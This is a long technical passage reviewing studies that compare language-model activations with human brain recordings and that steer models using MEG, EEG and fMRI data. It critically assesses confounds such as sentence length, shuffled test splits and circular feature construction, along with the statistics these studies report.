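### Evidence that models and brains share structure

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. Hadidi and colleagues describe this as the most cited study of its kind. GPT2-XL had the best brain scores and accounted for all the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that predicted the next word better tended to score higher, and even untrained models, with random weights, did surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language, and that the architecture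 of language models may itself make them more like brains.

Other groups found good fits in different recordings. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) confirmed that model activations map linearly onto the fMRI responses of 304 people listening to short stories. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) found that activations computed in context predict neural responses better than static word embeddings, which represent a word by the same numbers wherever it occurs. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025) found a similar benefit from context when people looked at pictures, with a language model's representation of the whole caption fitting activity in visual areas better than an average over the caption's separate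 words.

Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that earlier correlations between models and brains persist after reducing the number of dimensions, so they are not a by-product of fitting with too many dimensions. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. In all three languages, model activations predicted brain responses across a wide network that included areas beneath the cortex.

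The cross-lingual study also tried to explain why some layers fit better than others, but neither the unexpectedness of each word nor the number of dimensions the activations effectively use reproduced the pattern across layers. The study concludes that the fit is more robust than people had appreciated but less informative about shared computation. The model and the brain may simply represent word meanings in stable and similar ways, even if they arrive at those meanings differently.

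### Why predicting words and predicting brains go together

Antonello and Huth tested the idea that language models fit brains because both learn to predict words. They took 97 representations from several kinds of models, including language models, translation models and programs that label parts of speech. Brain scores correlated at 0.847 with how well a representation predicts the next word, much as Schrimpf and colleagues had found. But they correlated just as strongly, at 0.864, with how well a representation predicts the other 96, which measures how much generally useful information about language it contains.

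Antonello and Huth calculated how well each representation predicts the activations of a model that translates English into German. These scores had a correlation of 0.780 with the brain scores, although none of the five listeners was fluent in German. They propose a common cause: a representation that captures many features of language will be good at predicting words, translating and fitting brain recordings.

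A comparison of layers supports them. In GPT-2, later layers are better at predicting the next word, but brain scores peak between 60% and 80% of the way through the model and then drop sharply. In GPT-2 Small, the twelfth and last layer explained nothing in any part of the cortex that the ninth didn't already explain. If the brain computed something like the model's final predictions, the last layer should have been the best fit for at least a few voxels. The researchers accept that fMRI may be too coarse to detect such predictions, and they don't count their results as evidence that the brain does not predict.

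Some researchers have looked for more direct evidence by using future words to predict brain activity recorded before the listener hears them. This works slightly better than using past words alone. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026), a commentary on a newer study, explains that the statistics of language could produce this effect by themselves. Neighbouring words are related, so activity caused by the current word also carries some information about the next.

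Shared features of language are a reason to expect that a map between model and brain will preserve meaning. But language models learned those features from text, so if those features fully explain the fit, brain recordings will mostly yield directions that text could also have provided.

### Sentence length, position and shuffled tests

Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, concentrating on one in which people read short passages. Nine people read 96 passages of four sentences each in the first experiment, and six people read 72 passages of three or four sentences in the second. The dataset has one brain image per sentence.

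The original analysis assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. Brain images taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading, and this resemblance can improve a map's predictions. To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a control that contains no language and encodes only which passage a sentence belongs to and which sentences are close to it. When sentences were assigned at random, this control beat GPT2-XL in both experiments and accounted for 81.5% and 62.7% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. Hadidi and colleagues later added that some of that variance probably comes from language, because sentences in the same passage share a topic.

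Holding out whole passages removes the problem, and the language-free control then scores zero. GPT2-XL's early and late layers had the highest brain scores with shuffled sentences, but its middle layers scored highest when whole passages were held out. In the first experiment, the two rankings of layers were almost opposite, with a correlation of −0.93. A researcher who used the shuffled scores to decide where to steer would have chosen some of the worst-fitting layers.

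Even in the stricter test, simple features of the text explained most of the brain activity that GPT2-XL could predict. Feghhi and colleagues added these features to the regression one group at a time and calculated what share of the model's fit they explained.

| Features in the regression | Share of GPT2-XL's fit, first experiment | Share of GPT2-XL's fit, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
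| The above plus static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| The above plus the sense of each word in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| The above plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The first row alone accounted for 98.4% and 100% of the fit of an untrained GPT2-XL. A random network can reflect sentence length because one operation in its first layer makes the numbers for each token slightly positive on average, so their sum over a sentence grows with the number of words. Explaining the fit this way removes the main evidence for the idea that architecture alone makes a model resemble a brain.

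Hadidi and colleagues extended the analysis to 45 models and three ways of combining the activations of several tokens. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, models that predicted words better no longer had reliably better brain scores, unless the comparison included static word embeddings. Position and the number of words accounted for over 80% of GPT2-XL's fit in two of the datasets, and in the third once static embeddings were added. In the dataset of passages, adding GPT2-XL to these features significantly improved prediction in only about 3.4% of voxels. Three other language models gave similar results.

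Length and position accounted for well over a third of what GPT2-XL could predict about the brain in the first experiment, and more than half in the second. This raises doubt about whether recordings can serve as an anchor, because a steering direction derived from those recordings could include the effects of length and position, which the recordings were supposed to remove.

### Which claims survive

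The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed an early version of the second paper and posted his comments in *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed that shuffled tests are wrong for this kind of data but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field. Most of the studies he checked held out continuous stretches of a recording or entire stories. Much larger samples, including 100 people with fMRI and 95 with MEG, had also shown that models that predict words better fit brain recordings better. He found the three reanalysed datasets odd because they had few people and often used simplified sentences. The voxel selection might also favour the simple features, because it picks areas that respond strongly to any sentence, while an encoding model needs areas whose response varies between sentences.

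The published paper is more cautious than the preprint. Hadidi and colleagues titled the preprint *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, but in the new title they say only that spurious fits "can emerge". They now limit their conclusions to the three datasets and report that only one of 28 studies using other recordings had shuffled its data. They add that noise and small samples put large models at a disadvantage against simple features. Word position may also be less trivial than it sounds, because activity in some brain areas builds up over a sentence as the reader puts its meaning together. In one of the datasets, a model that registers word position could be picking up that process.

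Under proper tests, model activations still predict brain responses to new text, in large samples and several languages. Models that use context also still predict these responses better than static word embeddings do, even in the three reanalysed datasets. The main evidence for the claim about untrained models no longer holds. A model's fit to the brain correlates with its next-word prediction in some recordings but not in others. Antonello and Huth's German example shows that even where this correlation exists, it reveals little about the brain's goals.

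None of these claims is about what people want. The review *Linguistics and human brain* (2026) notes that most experiments have people passively read or listen, and few study conversation or how people communicate intent. A map fitted to such data might still contain information about intentions, but a high brain score is not evidence that it does.

### Differences between people's brains

Antonello and Huth fitted a separate encoding model for each voxel in each person, because the same location may serve different functions in different brains. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* also uses a separate map for each participant. A study may therefore fit hundreds of thousands of regressions, but how well its conclusions generalize to other people depends on the number of participants.

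Brain-recording studies often have too few participants for strong conclusions. Hadidi and colleagues compared GPT2-XL with their language-free control in five people who had electrodes on the brain. With five people, the smallest p-value their test can produce is 1 in 32, or 0.031, and it falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if all five differ in the same direction. All five did, so the p-value was 0.031. Counting voxels or electrodes as if they were independent people would give much smaller p-values without showing whether the result holds for other people. It could also let one person dominate the result, since 47 of the 97 electrodes in this dataset came from a single participant. Hadidi and colleagues avoided this by averaging within each person first.

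Steering is also harder when people's directions differ. Ana's direction is (1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 0) and Ben's is (1.2, −1.2, 1.2, 0), so their cosine is only one third. Their average is (1.2, 0, 1.2, 0), which has no formality component. Averaging has improved the direction if their opposite formality entries were noise, but it has removed a real difference if Ana's brain responds to formality in the opposite way to Ben's. To tell which, researchers would have to scan each person at least twice and check whether Ana's two directions resemble each other more than they resemble Ben's.

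Ana's and Ben's voxels don't correspond, but a researcher can easily compare the two directions because both lie in the same model's activation space. To find out whether a direction holds for people in general, the researcher could derive it from some participants and test it on others. Nastase recommends this kind of test for encoding models, along with tests on new stories and on words that never appeared in the fitting data.

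### Why a good fit does not justify intervention

Prediction can rely on correlation alone. Ana's direction predicts her responses reasonably well for any text in which cautious sentences are also long. Adding that direction to a model's activations is an intervention, which may make the model's text longer, more cautious, both or neither, depending on how the later layers process the change. The AxBench results showed that a direction can detect a property well and still steer a model badly.

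A good score does not even establish that the map has found the right features. *Back to the Feature* (2026), which uses recordings from electrodes in people listening to a story, criticises reducing a fit to one number, because the number hides which entries of the activation produce it. Those entries are what matter for steering. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about pictures, generated artificial judgements from each model in turn, and tested whether the fitting procedure could identify the model that had produced them. As their subtitle says, the best-fitting model isn't always the right one. The study concerns judgements about pictures, but it used the same kind of flexible linear map that connects activations to brains.

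However, steering may not need the right model of the brain. In a study of vision, *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a model that is useful as a tool and one that computes as the brain does. They think ordinary scores may be enough to find a good tool, while claims about shared computation need stronger evidence. A steering direction is a tool, so it only has to change the intended behaviour and little else. It could do that even if GPT-2 and the brain process sentences in completely different ways. Showing that it does requires an experiment that adds the direction and separates the contribution of the recordings from that of the activations.

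Scrambled recordings can help test whether the brain data contribute to a steering direction's effect, but the method of scrambling matters. Putting the brain images in random order breaks their link with the text, but also destroys the slow drift that makes neighbouring images alike. A direction from the real recordings might then outperform one from the scrambled recordings because of the drift. For testing encoding models, Nastase suggests rotating the whole recording in time, with the end wrapping around to the beginning, or rearranging it in blocks. Either method breaks the link but keeps most of the drift. Researchers could build one steering direction from the real recording and many from rotated copies, then add each to the same layer at the same strength. If the directions from rotated copies change the model's behaviour as well as the real one does, the useful part of the direction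 came from the model's activations.

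## Steering with recordings of people listening and reading

Andric's December 2025 experiment goes beyond encoding studies by steering a model with a direction derived from brain recordings and measuring how the text changes. Andric wants to use the recordings as a coordinate system for the model's activations that is grounded in something other than text. *Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG* (Short, Basart and Erisken, January 2026) uses a different method, in which readers' EEG changes how much attention a model gives each word. Andric and Short et al. both report effects, but it is much less clear that the effects come from anything in the recordings that text could not have supplied.

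### From MEG recordings to 20 axes

Andric used the MEG part of SMN4Lang, in which the 12 listeners each heard 60 Mandarin stories. The analysis starts with theta activity, which rises and falls about four to eight times a second. For two recording sites, A and B, it measures whether their theta waves keep a constant offset from each other. The measure is the phase-locking value:

PLV = |mean of e^(i(φ_A − φ_B))|

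Here φ is each wave's position in its cycle. The value is 1 if, for example, wave A always runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of wave B, and it approaches 0 as measurements accumulate if all offsets are equally likely. A list of these values for many pairs of sites describes how activity in different places is coordinated. Values from MEG need careful interpretation, because two neighbouring sensors can pick up the same source and appear synchronised when only one part of the brain is active.

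One spoken word is too short to give a reliable phase-locking value. At 150 words a minute, a word lasts 0.4 seconds, or about two or three theta cycles. Even if the two waves are unrelated, a phase-locking value calculated from just two random phase offsets is 0.64 on average. Any usable pattern for a word therefore has to pool information from many moments in the recordings.

Andric pooled the brain recordings with a regression on three features of the text: how common a word is, its part of speech, and its embedding change, a measure of how much a GPT model's representation shifts when the word arrives. The resulting atlas contains the brain pattern that the regression predicts for each word. The rest of the analysis uses these predicted patterns instead of the measured ones.

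The next step is independent component analysis (ICA), which separates mixed signals. For example, if two people talk in a room with two microphones, each microphone picks up both voices. ICA recovers the separate voices by finding combinations of the two recordings that are as statistically independent as possible. Andric used it to split the atlas into 20 components, or axes, and every word has a score on each axis. The axes come without labels, so Andric interpreted them by comparing the scores with independent word lists and with labels for named entities such as people and places, and used part of speech and word frequency as sanity checks.

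Finally, Andric fitted an adapter, a ridge regression that predicts a word's axis scores from TinyLlama's activations at one layer. For each axis, the adapter has a list w of weights, one for each entry of the activation h. The model's score on the axis is the weighted sum w·h, and steering adds αw to the activation while the model writes.

TinyLlama was trained mostly on English text and code, so it was not an ideal choice for finding subtle patterns in people's responses to Mandarin. However, it is small enough to run many comparisons with little compute.

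### How the steered text changed

The axis that Andric calls robust tracks word frequency and works in a middle layer of TinyLlama. Andric compared how this axis and two directions made without brain data affected the frequency of the words in the model's text. One of the two directions was an ordinary difference of means, and the other was a text probe, a linear map fitted to text labels the way the adapter is fitted to axis scores.

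| Steering direction | Effect on word frequency (d) |
|---|---|
| Brain axis | 0.92 |
| Difference of means | 1.67 |
| Text probe | −0.30 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation. If both sets of texts have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, a d of 0.92 means that a text steered along the brain axis has a higher word frequency than a random comparison text about 74% of the time. Steering with the difference of means gives 88%, and steering with the text probe gives 42%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

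For changing word frequency, the ordinary difference-of-means method is the better choice on this measure. It had almost twice the effect of the brain axis, and it needs only two lists of examples and no scanner. Andric emphasises a different comparison, in which the brain axis beats the text probe. To show that the brain axis is the better choice overall, a researcher would have to show that it damages the text less than the difference of means for the same change in frequency, over a range of steering strengths.

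Andric also steered with a random direction, which had no effect on the adapter score. Random directions are easy to beat in any case, and here the arithmetic almost guarantees the result. Steering along w changes the score by a fixed amount:

w·(h + αw) = w·h + α(w·w)

In the earlier example of cautious texts, the vector was (3, 1) and the new token, at (2, 5), scored 11. Adding half the vector moved the token to (3.5, 5.5), which scores 16. The increase of 5 is 0.5 × (9 + 1), and it would have been the same if (3, 1) had been chosen at random. Adding (−1, 3), which is perpendicular to (3, 1), would have left the score at 11. TinyLlama's activations have 2,048 entries, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with w. Steering in a random direction must therefore barely change the score if it is read at the layer where the steering happens. The frequencies of the words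 the model writes are better evidence, because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that they will change.

Steering can also change word frequency by damaging the text, as when a model repeats "the" over and over. Andric checked for damage with perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among 20 words. The brain axis produced lower perplexity than the text probe, and it still changed word frequency when Andric compared texts with matching perplexity. Matching was needed because common words are easier to predict, so a shift toward them can lower perplexity without improving the text. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity, so ruling out repetition would require reading the outputs or measuring it directly.

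Results in other models were mixed. Andric fitted adapters for GPT-2 and Qwen2-0.5B, which are also small, and found consistent steering along a different axis in all three models. This axis separates function words, such as "of" and "the", from content words, such as "table". Steering along it also changed the words in the text when perplexity was matched. The frequency axis had no equally consistent result across the three models. The two axes partly overlap, because the most common words in a language are mostly function words.

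At layer 4 of TinyLlama, the effects were large but inconsistent, and Andric sensibly treats them as secondary. TinyLlama has 22 layers, so 20 axes allow 440 combinations of axis and layer in that model alone. If all were tested and none had a real effect, about 22 would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

### Why the brain axis and the ordinary vector differ

The brain axis and the difference of means both shift word frequency, yet the cosine between them is close to zero. Two methods can produce nearly perpendicular directions from the same labels, so the low cosine does not establish that the recordings revealed a second way to control word frequency that text did not.

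Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is a word's frequency plus ten times the length of its sentence, and the second is the sentence length alone. A regression predicts frequency by subtracting ten times the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −10). If common and rare words come from sentences that are equally long on average, their mean activations differ only in the first entry, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). The cosine between the two directions is about 0.1, even though both come from the same words and frequencies and no brain data is involved.

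The example also suggests why a text probe can fail at steering. The weights (1, −10) are right for prediction because they cancel out the length. But adding them to an activation mostly pushes the second entry far down, which doesn't happen when the model processes a common word, and this change may affect the later layers in many different ways. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that linear probes detected concepts well but steered worse than the difference of means, so Andric's text probe was a weak baseline.

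The probe based on text labels may also have failed because of its set-up. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts that seem impossible to steer can become steerable after a slight change in which tokens and layers supply the activations. One probe's failure in one set-up is therefore weak evidence about what text labels can do.

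The adapter is also a regression, so its weights have the same weakness as the probe's. The two differ mainly in their labels, which were axis scores for the adapter. Comparing the adapter with a range of text probes, fitted to the same words with the same penalty, would therefore isolate the value of the brain data. Whether the brain axis outperforms the text probes depends on where the axis scores come from.

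### How much of the atlas comes from the brain

Each pattern in the atlas is a prediction from a word's frequency, part of speech and embedding change. Two words with the same values on all three get the same pattern, no matter how differently the listeners' brains responded to them. For example, the Mandarin words for "kindness" and "cruelty" are both nouns. If they were also equally common and had the same embedding change, the atlas could not distinguish them, and neither could any axis or steering direction built from it.

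This also limits the number of axes. With a linear regression, every word's pattern is a weighted sum of a few fixed brain patterns, one for each text feature, and the word's features are the weights. Frequency adds one dimension, and embedding change adds another if it is a single number. Part of speech adds one fewer than the number of categories, because a word in none of the other categories must be in the last. The total is the number of categories plus one, and it doesn't increase with more listeners, sensors or hours of MEG.

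The Universal Dependencies scheme, which linguists use across languages, has 17 parts of speech. With that scheme, the atlas would have at most 18 dimensions, so at least two of the 20 axes would have to be numerical artifacts. The Chinese Treebank scheme has 33 parts of speech, which would allow up to 34 dimensions, enough for 20 genuine axes. With either scheme, every axis is a combination of text features.

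Using ICA makes the problem worse, for the same reason that it works on the two microphone recordings. Moving the microphones changes both recordings, but ICA still recovers the same two voices. In the atlas, the text features correspond to the voices, and the brain affects only how they are mixed. Suppose a word has a frequency of 2 and a score of 1 for being a function word. In one listener, the two brain measurements are the sum and the difference of these numbers, 3 and 1. In another listener, the first measurement is twice the frequency plus the function-word score, and the second is the function-word score alone, which gives 5 and 1. The measurements differ, but either pair can be combined to recover the frequency: (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (5 − 1)/2 = 2.

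ICA isn't given the mixing rule. It searches all the combinations for the most independent ones, and the set of combinations is the same for both listeners. So when the regression is linear, ICA looks for independence across words, and no dimensions are discarded, any brain would give the same axes, apart from their order and sign. Almost any table of random numbers would also give these axes if it replaced the regression's brain patterns. The recordings regain some influence if the atlas has more than 20 dimensions, because the usual procedure first keeps the 20 in which the brain patterns vary most, and this can affect which combinations of text features are kept.

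The same reasoning carries through to the steering direction. Earlier, the algebra of ridge regression showed that a recording enters a steering direction only as a set of labels for the stimuli. Here the labels themselves are sums of text features. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the features, and an axis score is c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …, the adapter's weights are

w = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …

where w₁ is the text probe for the first feature, w₂ is the probe for the second, and all the probes use the same words and penalty as the adapter. An axis made of 0.8 times frequency minus 0.5 times function-word status gives 0.8 times the frequency probe minus 0.5 times the function-word probe. At most, the brain data choose the multipliers. A mixture of probes might well steer better than the frequency probe alone, which could explain the gap between 0.92 and −0.30, but a researcher could search for a good mixture without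 recording anyone.

Andric's ablation supports the same conclusion. When Andric rebuilt the atlas without word frequency, the frequency axis's correlation fell to 0.19, which leaves less than 4% of the variance in common. An axis that came from the regression's inputs should disappear like this when its input is removed. An axis discovered in the MEG recordings should survive better, since the listeners' brains responded to common and rare words whether or not the regression included frequency.

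Andric recognises the risk of circularity and replies that the axes are stable. Rebuilding the atlas without the GPT model's embedding change, or with static word2vec embeddings instead, produced axes that correlated with the originals at 0.64 to 0.95. This eases the concern that the axes reappear in GPT-2 or TinyLlama only because they depend on features from a GPT model. But the test removes or replaces only one of the three text features. It keeps frequency and part of speech, which are the features behind the two axes that steer best.

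The checks against independent word lists have a similar gap. The lists come from research separate from the atlas, but the properties of words are correlated with each other. Function words, for example, tend to be both common and abstract, so an axis built from frequency and part of speech will correlate with concreteness ratings even if the brain recordings contributed nothing.

Andric also looked for the axes in SMN4Lang's fMRI data for the same stories. The data showed signs of a relationship for embedding change and word frequency, but these depended on assumptions about the timing of the blood response. Andric calls this analysis exploratory and treats it as evidence only about the group. Even a firm result would mainly confirm the widely accepted view that brains respond to how common a word is.

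There is a reasonable case for using predicted patterns, because single-word MEG is extremely noisy and the regression keeps the part of the response that recurs. But that part isn't needed for an anchor, since anyone can look up word frequency without brain recordings. It would be more informative to subtract the predicted patterns from the measured ones and build the axes from the remainder. The remainder would be noisy, though, and six hours per person might not be enough to find anything in it.

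An easier test would be to rotate the existing MEG recordings in time and rebuild the atlas. If the frequency axis reappears and steers TinyLlama equally well, the recordings did not produce it. The axis probably would reappear, since ICA would still be searching combinations of the same text features.

### Weighting a model's attention with EEG

Short and colleagues change the model's attention instead of adding a vector. Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the activation the model is computing. At every step, it gives the earlier tokens weights that sum to 1, then adds up information from them in proportion to their weights.

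Their method follows InstABoost, which *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced to make models follow instructions more closely. InstABoost raises the attention that a model pays to the instruction in its prompt. In the version that *Instruction Following by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models* describes, it adds a constant to the raw attention scores of the instruction's tokens, at every layer. The model converts raw scores into weights with an exponential, so adding b multiplies a token's share by e^b before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1:

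a′ⱼ = aⱼe^(bⱼ) / Σₖ aₖe^(bₖ)

Suppose three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second gets a boost of 0.69, which doubles its weight before rescaling. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15. The second word now has the largest weight, and the other two have lost influence even though nobody marked them as unimportant. The later InstABoost paper warns that too much boosting can suppress context the model needs in this way.

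In the EEG version, the boost depends on how readers' brains responded to each word. Short and colleagues increased the contribution of theta and gamma activity and suppressed that of alpha. Gamma activity is above about 30 cycles a second, and alpha is about 8 to 13. Alpha activity often weakens when people concentrate on something they see, so it is a plausible sign of inattention. The researchers applied the resulting weights in the early layers of Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, without further training.

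This intervention can only emphasise what the passage already contains, because changing the attention weights changes how the model mixes information from the passage's words. It can't introduce a wish that the reader had but the passage doesn't mention.

The recordings come from ZuCo, a public corpus of EEG and eye movements from people reading English sentences. Harada and Oseki (2025) infer preference labels from this kind of data in *Cognitive Feedback*. In part of the corpus people just read, and in another part they looked for a particular relation in each sentence, such as who worked for whom.

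On reading comprehension, the EEG weights raised the model's accuracy by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. Short and colleagues call the gains modest but consistent, and the work preliminary. To judge whether such a gain could be due to chance, readers need to know how many answers changed in each direction as well as the net gain. On a test of 400 questions, the largest gain would be about six more correct answers. If the weights corrected six answers and spoiled none, chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If they corrected ten and spoiled four, the net gain would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

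Short and colleagues also ran the method with shuffled EEG and with EEG out of step with the words. They report that these controls confirm that the gains depend on the timing of the brain activity relative to the text. These are better controls than a random vector because they keep the real signals and break only their link to the words. The result counts against the possibility that any uneven disturbance of attention helps the model.

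### What EEG adds to the text and the eyes

The shuffled control does not rule out another explanation. People look longer at long and rare words, and researchers usually match EEG to words in ZuCo by when the reader's eyes rested on each word. The signal for a word can therefore reflect its length, its rarity and the reader's eye movements. Shuffling breaks the signal's link to all three at once. If giving more attention to long, rare words helps Llama answer questions, correctly timed EEG will beat shuffled EEG even if the brain activity adds no further information.

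Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing the EEG weights with weights based on word length, word rarity or how long the eyes spent on each word, keeping the overall strength the same. Work on decoding text from EEG already uses this kind of control. *EEGHyena2* (2026) tries to reconstruct what ZuCo participants were reading. Its system is given the first word and uses the number of fixations, or pauses of the eyes, to set the length of the output. These hints alone can make the output overlap with the right answer, so the control gives them to a language model without any EEG.

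Relevant words can also be identified well from text alone, without brain recordings. *From Word Embedding to Reading Embedding Using Large Language Model* combined EEG with eye tracking from nine people to identify words relevant to a question. This was 68.7% accurate on a balanced set, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only BERT's representations of the words reached 92.7%. GPT models had made the labels, which favours the text classifier, but the gap is large. For Llama, the equivalent baseline would be to boost words that another language model had marked as relevant.

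In Short and colleagues' results, the gains were clearest with EEG averaged over participants who were reading for a task. These readers knew what they were looking for, so their brain activity may have marked the parts of the sentence that contained it. That would be information about a goal, but the experimenters had set the goal and could have typed it into the prompt. Averaging also removes whatever was particular to one reader and keeps the group's shared response, which is the part most likely to follow from the text and the task.

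An experiment on goals would hold the text fixed and vary what people wanted from it. Two groups could read the same passage while looking for different things, and the model would then receive the passage and a question vague enough to fit either goal. If each group's EEG steered the model toward that group's goal, the recordings would have supplied information missing from the prompt. *AAD-LLM* does something similar with sound. A listener hears several people talking at once, electrodes inside the skull reveal which speaker the listener is following, and the model answers questions about that speaker. The audio is the same whichever speaker the listener chooses, so the model cannot infer the choice from its ordinary input.

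Andric measured the vocabulary of the model's text, and Short and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on questions with known answers. Neither experiment included two people who wanted different things from the same words, so neither could have detected an intention even if the recordings contained information about one.

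## Steering reasoning with fMRI

Solving a logic problem requires working out something the text doesn't state, so a scan of someone solving one might reflect more than word frequency or where readers paid attention. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues used fMRI scans of people solving such problems to change the activations of language models that had got the same problems wrong, and also to train models. This is the most direct test so far of steering activations with brain data. Its two most striking results, a 100% rate of corrected answers and an accuracy gain of up to 13 points, depend heavily on how the experiments were set up.

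### The problems and the fit

The scans come from a public dataset in which young adults solved two kinds of deductive problem. In the syllogistic problems, they might learn that all blons are pink, that all pink things are young and that Ken is a blon, then judge whether Ken is pink. In the transitive problems, they might learn that Ned is slower than Max, Max is slower than Sam and Sam is slower than Rob, then judge whether Sam is slower than Ned. The made-up words stop people and models from relying on prior knowledge. The sentences appeared two seconds apart, and participants then had six seconds to press one of two buttons.

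Xiao and colleagues used data from 10 of the 17 participants. They excluded six who had missing answers or scored below chance in at least one session, and one whose brain image they could not process well. They also removed two problems with contradictory premises, which left 36 syllogistic and 34 transitive problems. Each person therefore contributed only 70 brain responses, whereas Antonello and Huth had thousands of images per person. Xiao and colleagues kept the most responsive tenth of each person's voxels in regions that earlier studies had linked to deduction.

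The brain score is 76% across both kinds of problem and 27% within either kind, and the gap comes mostly from distinguishing the two kinds. Suppose a voxel's responses are 0 and 2 for two syllogistic problems, and 4 and 6 for two transitive problems. A model that uses only the kind of problem could predict 1 for both syllogistic problems and 5 for both transitive ones. Its predictions would have a correlation of 0.89 with the responses across all four problems, but wouldn't explain any of the differences within either kind.

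Untrained models showed the same pattern, scoring close to zero within each kind of problem but above zero across both, because even a random network receives different words for the two kinds. The way the scans were processed may have added to the difference, since Xiao and colleagues estimated brain responses separately for each kind, using a different average response time.

The paper describes the scores as shares of the explainable variance, but they are correlations divided by a noise ceiling. Squaring them gives shares of about 58% and 7%. Within one kind of problem, the correlation before dividing by the ceiling is only about 0.08, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variance in a scan. The steering method fits a separate map for each kind of problem, so it relies on this weak relationship and doesn't benefit from the 76% score.

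Even a better score would not show that the models and participants reason alike. *Far from the Shallow*, a study of brain activity during language comprehension, found that ordinary model activations predict that activity mainly through shallow features of language, which hide the smaller contribution of reasoning.

### Moving a wrong answer toward a scan

The first method is a form of steering. For each person and each of the model's middle layers, Xiao and colleagues fit an encoding model, W, by ridge regression. They then take a problem that the model got wrong and the person got right. The regression turns the model's activation r into a predicted scan, Wr. The cosine between Wr and the person's real scan v gives their similarity, S. The gradient of S is the direction in which a small change to r raises the similarity fastest:

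∇S = Wᵀ(v̂ − Sû) / |Wr|

Here v̂ and û are v and Wr scaled to length 1. The term Wᵀv̂ maps the scan back into the model's activation space, as in the earlier derivation of a steering direction. The other term removes the part of the scan that the activation already matches.

In a toy example, an activation has two entries and a scan has two voxels. The map copies the first entry to the first voxel and doubles the second entry for the second voxel, so an activation of (4, 0) predicts a scan of (4, 0). If the real scan is (3, 4), the similarity is 0.6 and the gradient is (0, 0.4). A step of length 1 along the gradient increases only the second entry, giving an activation of (4, 1). This predicts a scan of (4, 2) and raises the similarity to 0.89.

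The real procedure takes up to 200 small steps. The activation can move at most α times σ from its starting point, where σ is the typical distance between one problem's activation and the average over all problems. The largest α is 10, so an activation can move up to ten times that typical distance. Every five steps, the procedure runs the model with the changed activations and checks its answer. If the answer is right, the procedure stops and counts a success.

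The method also leaves out the regression's intercept, the constant that corrects for the difference between the average scan and the average mapped activation. This adds the same push for every problem of one kind. The push had almost no effect by itself, but the method worked better with it. Part of each successful direction is therefore unrelated to the particular problem.

### Why every wrong answer could be corrected

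With this procedure, Xiao and colleagues corrected every wrong answer from six models. But each question has only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always corrects it. The procedure checks the answer up to 40 times per scan, and a problem counts as corrected if the procedure succeeds with the scan of any participant who solved it. With ten participants, a problem can have up to 400 chances to be corrected.

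Success rates for individual participants ranged from 52% to 86%. If eight people solved a problem and each of their scans had an independent 52% chance of correcting the model, at least one scan would succeed 99.7% of the time. The scans are not independent, but the calculation shows how modest individual rates can produce a combined rate of 100%.

The comparison with random data is more informative. With a small bound, the scans corrected far more answers than random signals put through the same procedure, and more than random directions. The scans evidently help the search find a small change that switches the answer. This matters less at wide bounds, because the search can make much larger changes.

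This kind of search can also make right answers wrong. When Xiao and colleagues applied a similar procedure, with at most 50 steps, to problems the models had already solved, it made 1.6% of the answers wrong at an α of 1, 13.0% at 2 and 37.6% at 10. They argue that these problems can't test whether models and brains share a space, because a person's brain state may lie closer to the boundary between the two answers than the model's activation does, even if both are on the correct side. That is a reasonable point about shared structure, but someone using the method on new problems wouldn't know which of the model's answers were wrong.

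Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right. If a scan corrects 70% of the wrong answers but spoils 37.6% of the right ones, the model gains 14 correct answers and loses about 30, ending up with 64. The actual balance would depend on the model, the bound and the number of steps, but the rate of corrected answers alone does not show whether accuracy improved.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) counted both the answers that steering corrected and those it spoiled in a tiny model trained to solve arithmetic puzzles. A linear classifier predicted from the model's activations whether its solution would be right, scoring about 0.94 by the end, where 0.5 is chance. But steering along directions for correctness didn't reliably help. On 256 test problems, steering with a difference of means corrected five answers and spoiled four, while steering with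 the classifier's direction throughout the model's attention components corrected three and spoiled seven. Counting only the corrected answers would have made either direction look helpful. The model has only 3 million parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

### One direction for new problems

A practical steering vector has to work without a new scan or an answer key. To make one, Xiao and colleagues averaged the successful changes for each kind of problem and added the average to the model's activations on new problems. The new problems used different made-up words and adjectives, were split evenly between true and false conclusions, and presented the premises in every possible order. The averaged directions improved accuracy for four of the six models. Random directions did little, even though the researchers tuned the strength of both kinds. The method also helped a small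 model that writes out its reasoning before answering, when the researchers added the direction to every token of that reasoning.

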